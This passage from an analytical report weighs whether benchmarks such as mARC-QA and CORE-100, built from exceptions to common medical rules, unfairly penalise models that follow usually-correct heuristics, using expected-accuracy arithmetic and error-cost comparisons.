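These findings show that the problem exists in hospitals, but they don't show that models handle it as badly there as they do on MedEinst or mARC-QA. To find out, researchers could record a model's suggestions for every patient who comes to a clinic, then compare them with the final diagnoses. They would need to report typical and atypical patients separately, because a model could fail on many of the atypical patients, who are the smaller group, and still score well overall.

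### When the usual answer is the sensible one

Some critics object that these tests punish good judgment. If a rule is nearly always right, following it may be the rational choice, and a test made of exceptions will make a sensible solver look foolish. The strength of this objection depends on how common the exceptions are. If a share c of real cases are conflict cases,

Expected accuracy = c × conflict score + (1 − c) × control score

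The table compares four solvers. The first three are invented, and the fourth uses the ten models' average scores on CORE-100, the paired questions about hidden constraints.

| Solver | Conflict score | Control score | Accuracy with 1% conflict cases | Accuracy with 20% conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the rule | 0% | 100% | 99.0% | 80.0% |
| Works through every case | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
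| Follows the rule unless something rules it out | 80% | 99% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Average model on CORE-100 | 94% | 78% | 78.2% | 81.2% |

When 1% of cases are conflict cases, the solver that always follows the rule has the highest accuracy, even though it fails every conflict item. It beats the solver that works through every case by 9 points. The two are equal at 10%, and the rule-following solver trails by 10 points at 20%. The average CORE-100 model has the best conflict score but the lowest accuracy at 1%, because it so often rejects a rule that is right. The real share of conflict cases among everyday questions is unknown, so these figures don't predict how useful those models are.

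The objection is therefore correct about accuracy when exceptions are rare. For the same reason, a score on a test where at least half the items are conflict items can't be read as a success rate in everyday use. But accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even though some medical mistakes are worse than others. Sending someone home with an undiagnosed clot in the lungs can be fatal, while an unnecessary scan usually means lost time, expense and some radiation.

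If 10 of 1,000 patients are conflict cases, a doctor who always follows the rule misses all 10. A doctor who works through every case with 90% accuracy misses only one, but makes 99 mistakes on the other 990 patients. Avoiding nine missed conflict cases outweighs making those 99 mistakes if a missed conflict case is more than 11 times as bad as one of them. If 200 of the patients are conflict cases, working through every case is better even if a missed conflict case is only half as bad as another mistake.

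There is also usually an option between always following a rule and never trusting it. The third solver in the table misses two of the 10 conflict cases and makes about 10 mistakes on the other patients. This is better than always following the rule if a missed conflict case is more than about 1.25 times as bad as another mistake. In defence of mARC-QA, Kim and colleagues accept that the heuristics are useful and say that the test is meant to show whether a solver can set one aside when it would do harm.

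How well this defence works depends on the item. A patient without a brain can't have a brain bleed, however common bleeds are among people on blood thinners, so nothing supports the usual answer. The evidence about the 22-year-old's chest pain leaves real doubt, and a good doctor should consider how common each disease is. Choosing the likelier one is then sound reasoning, and a test that marks it wrong may be penalising the skill it was meant to measure.
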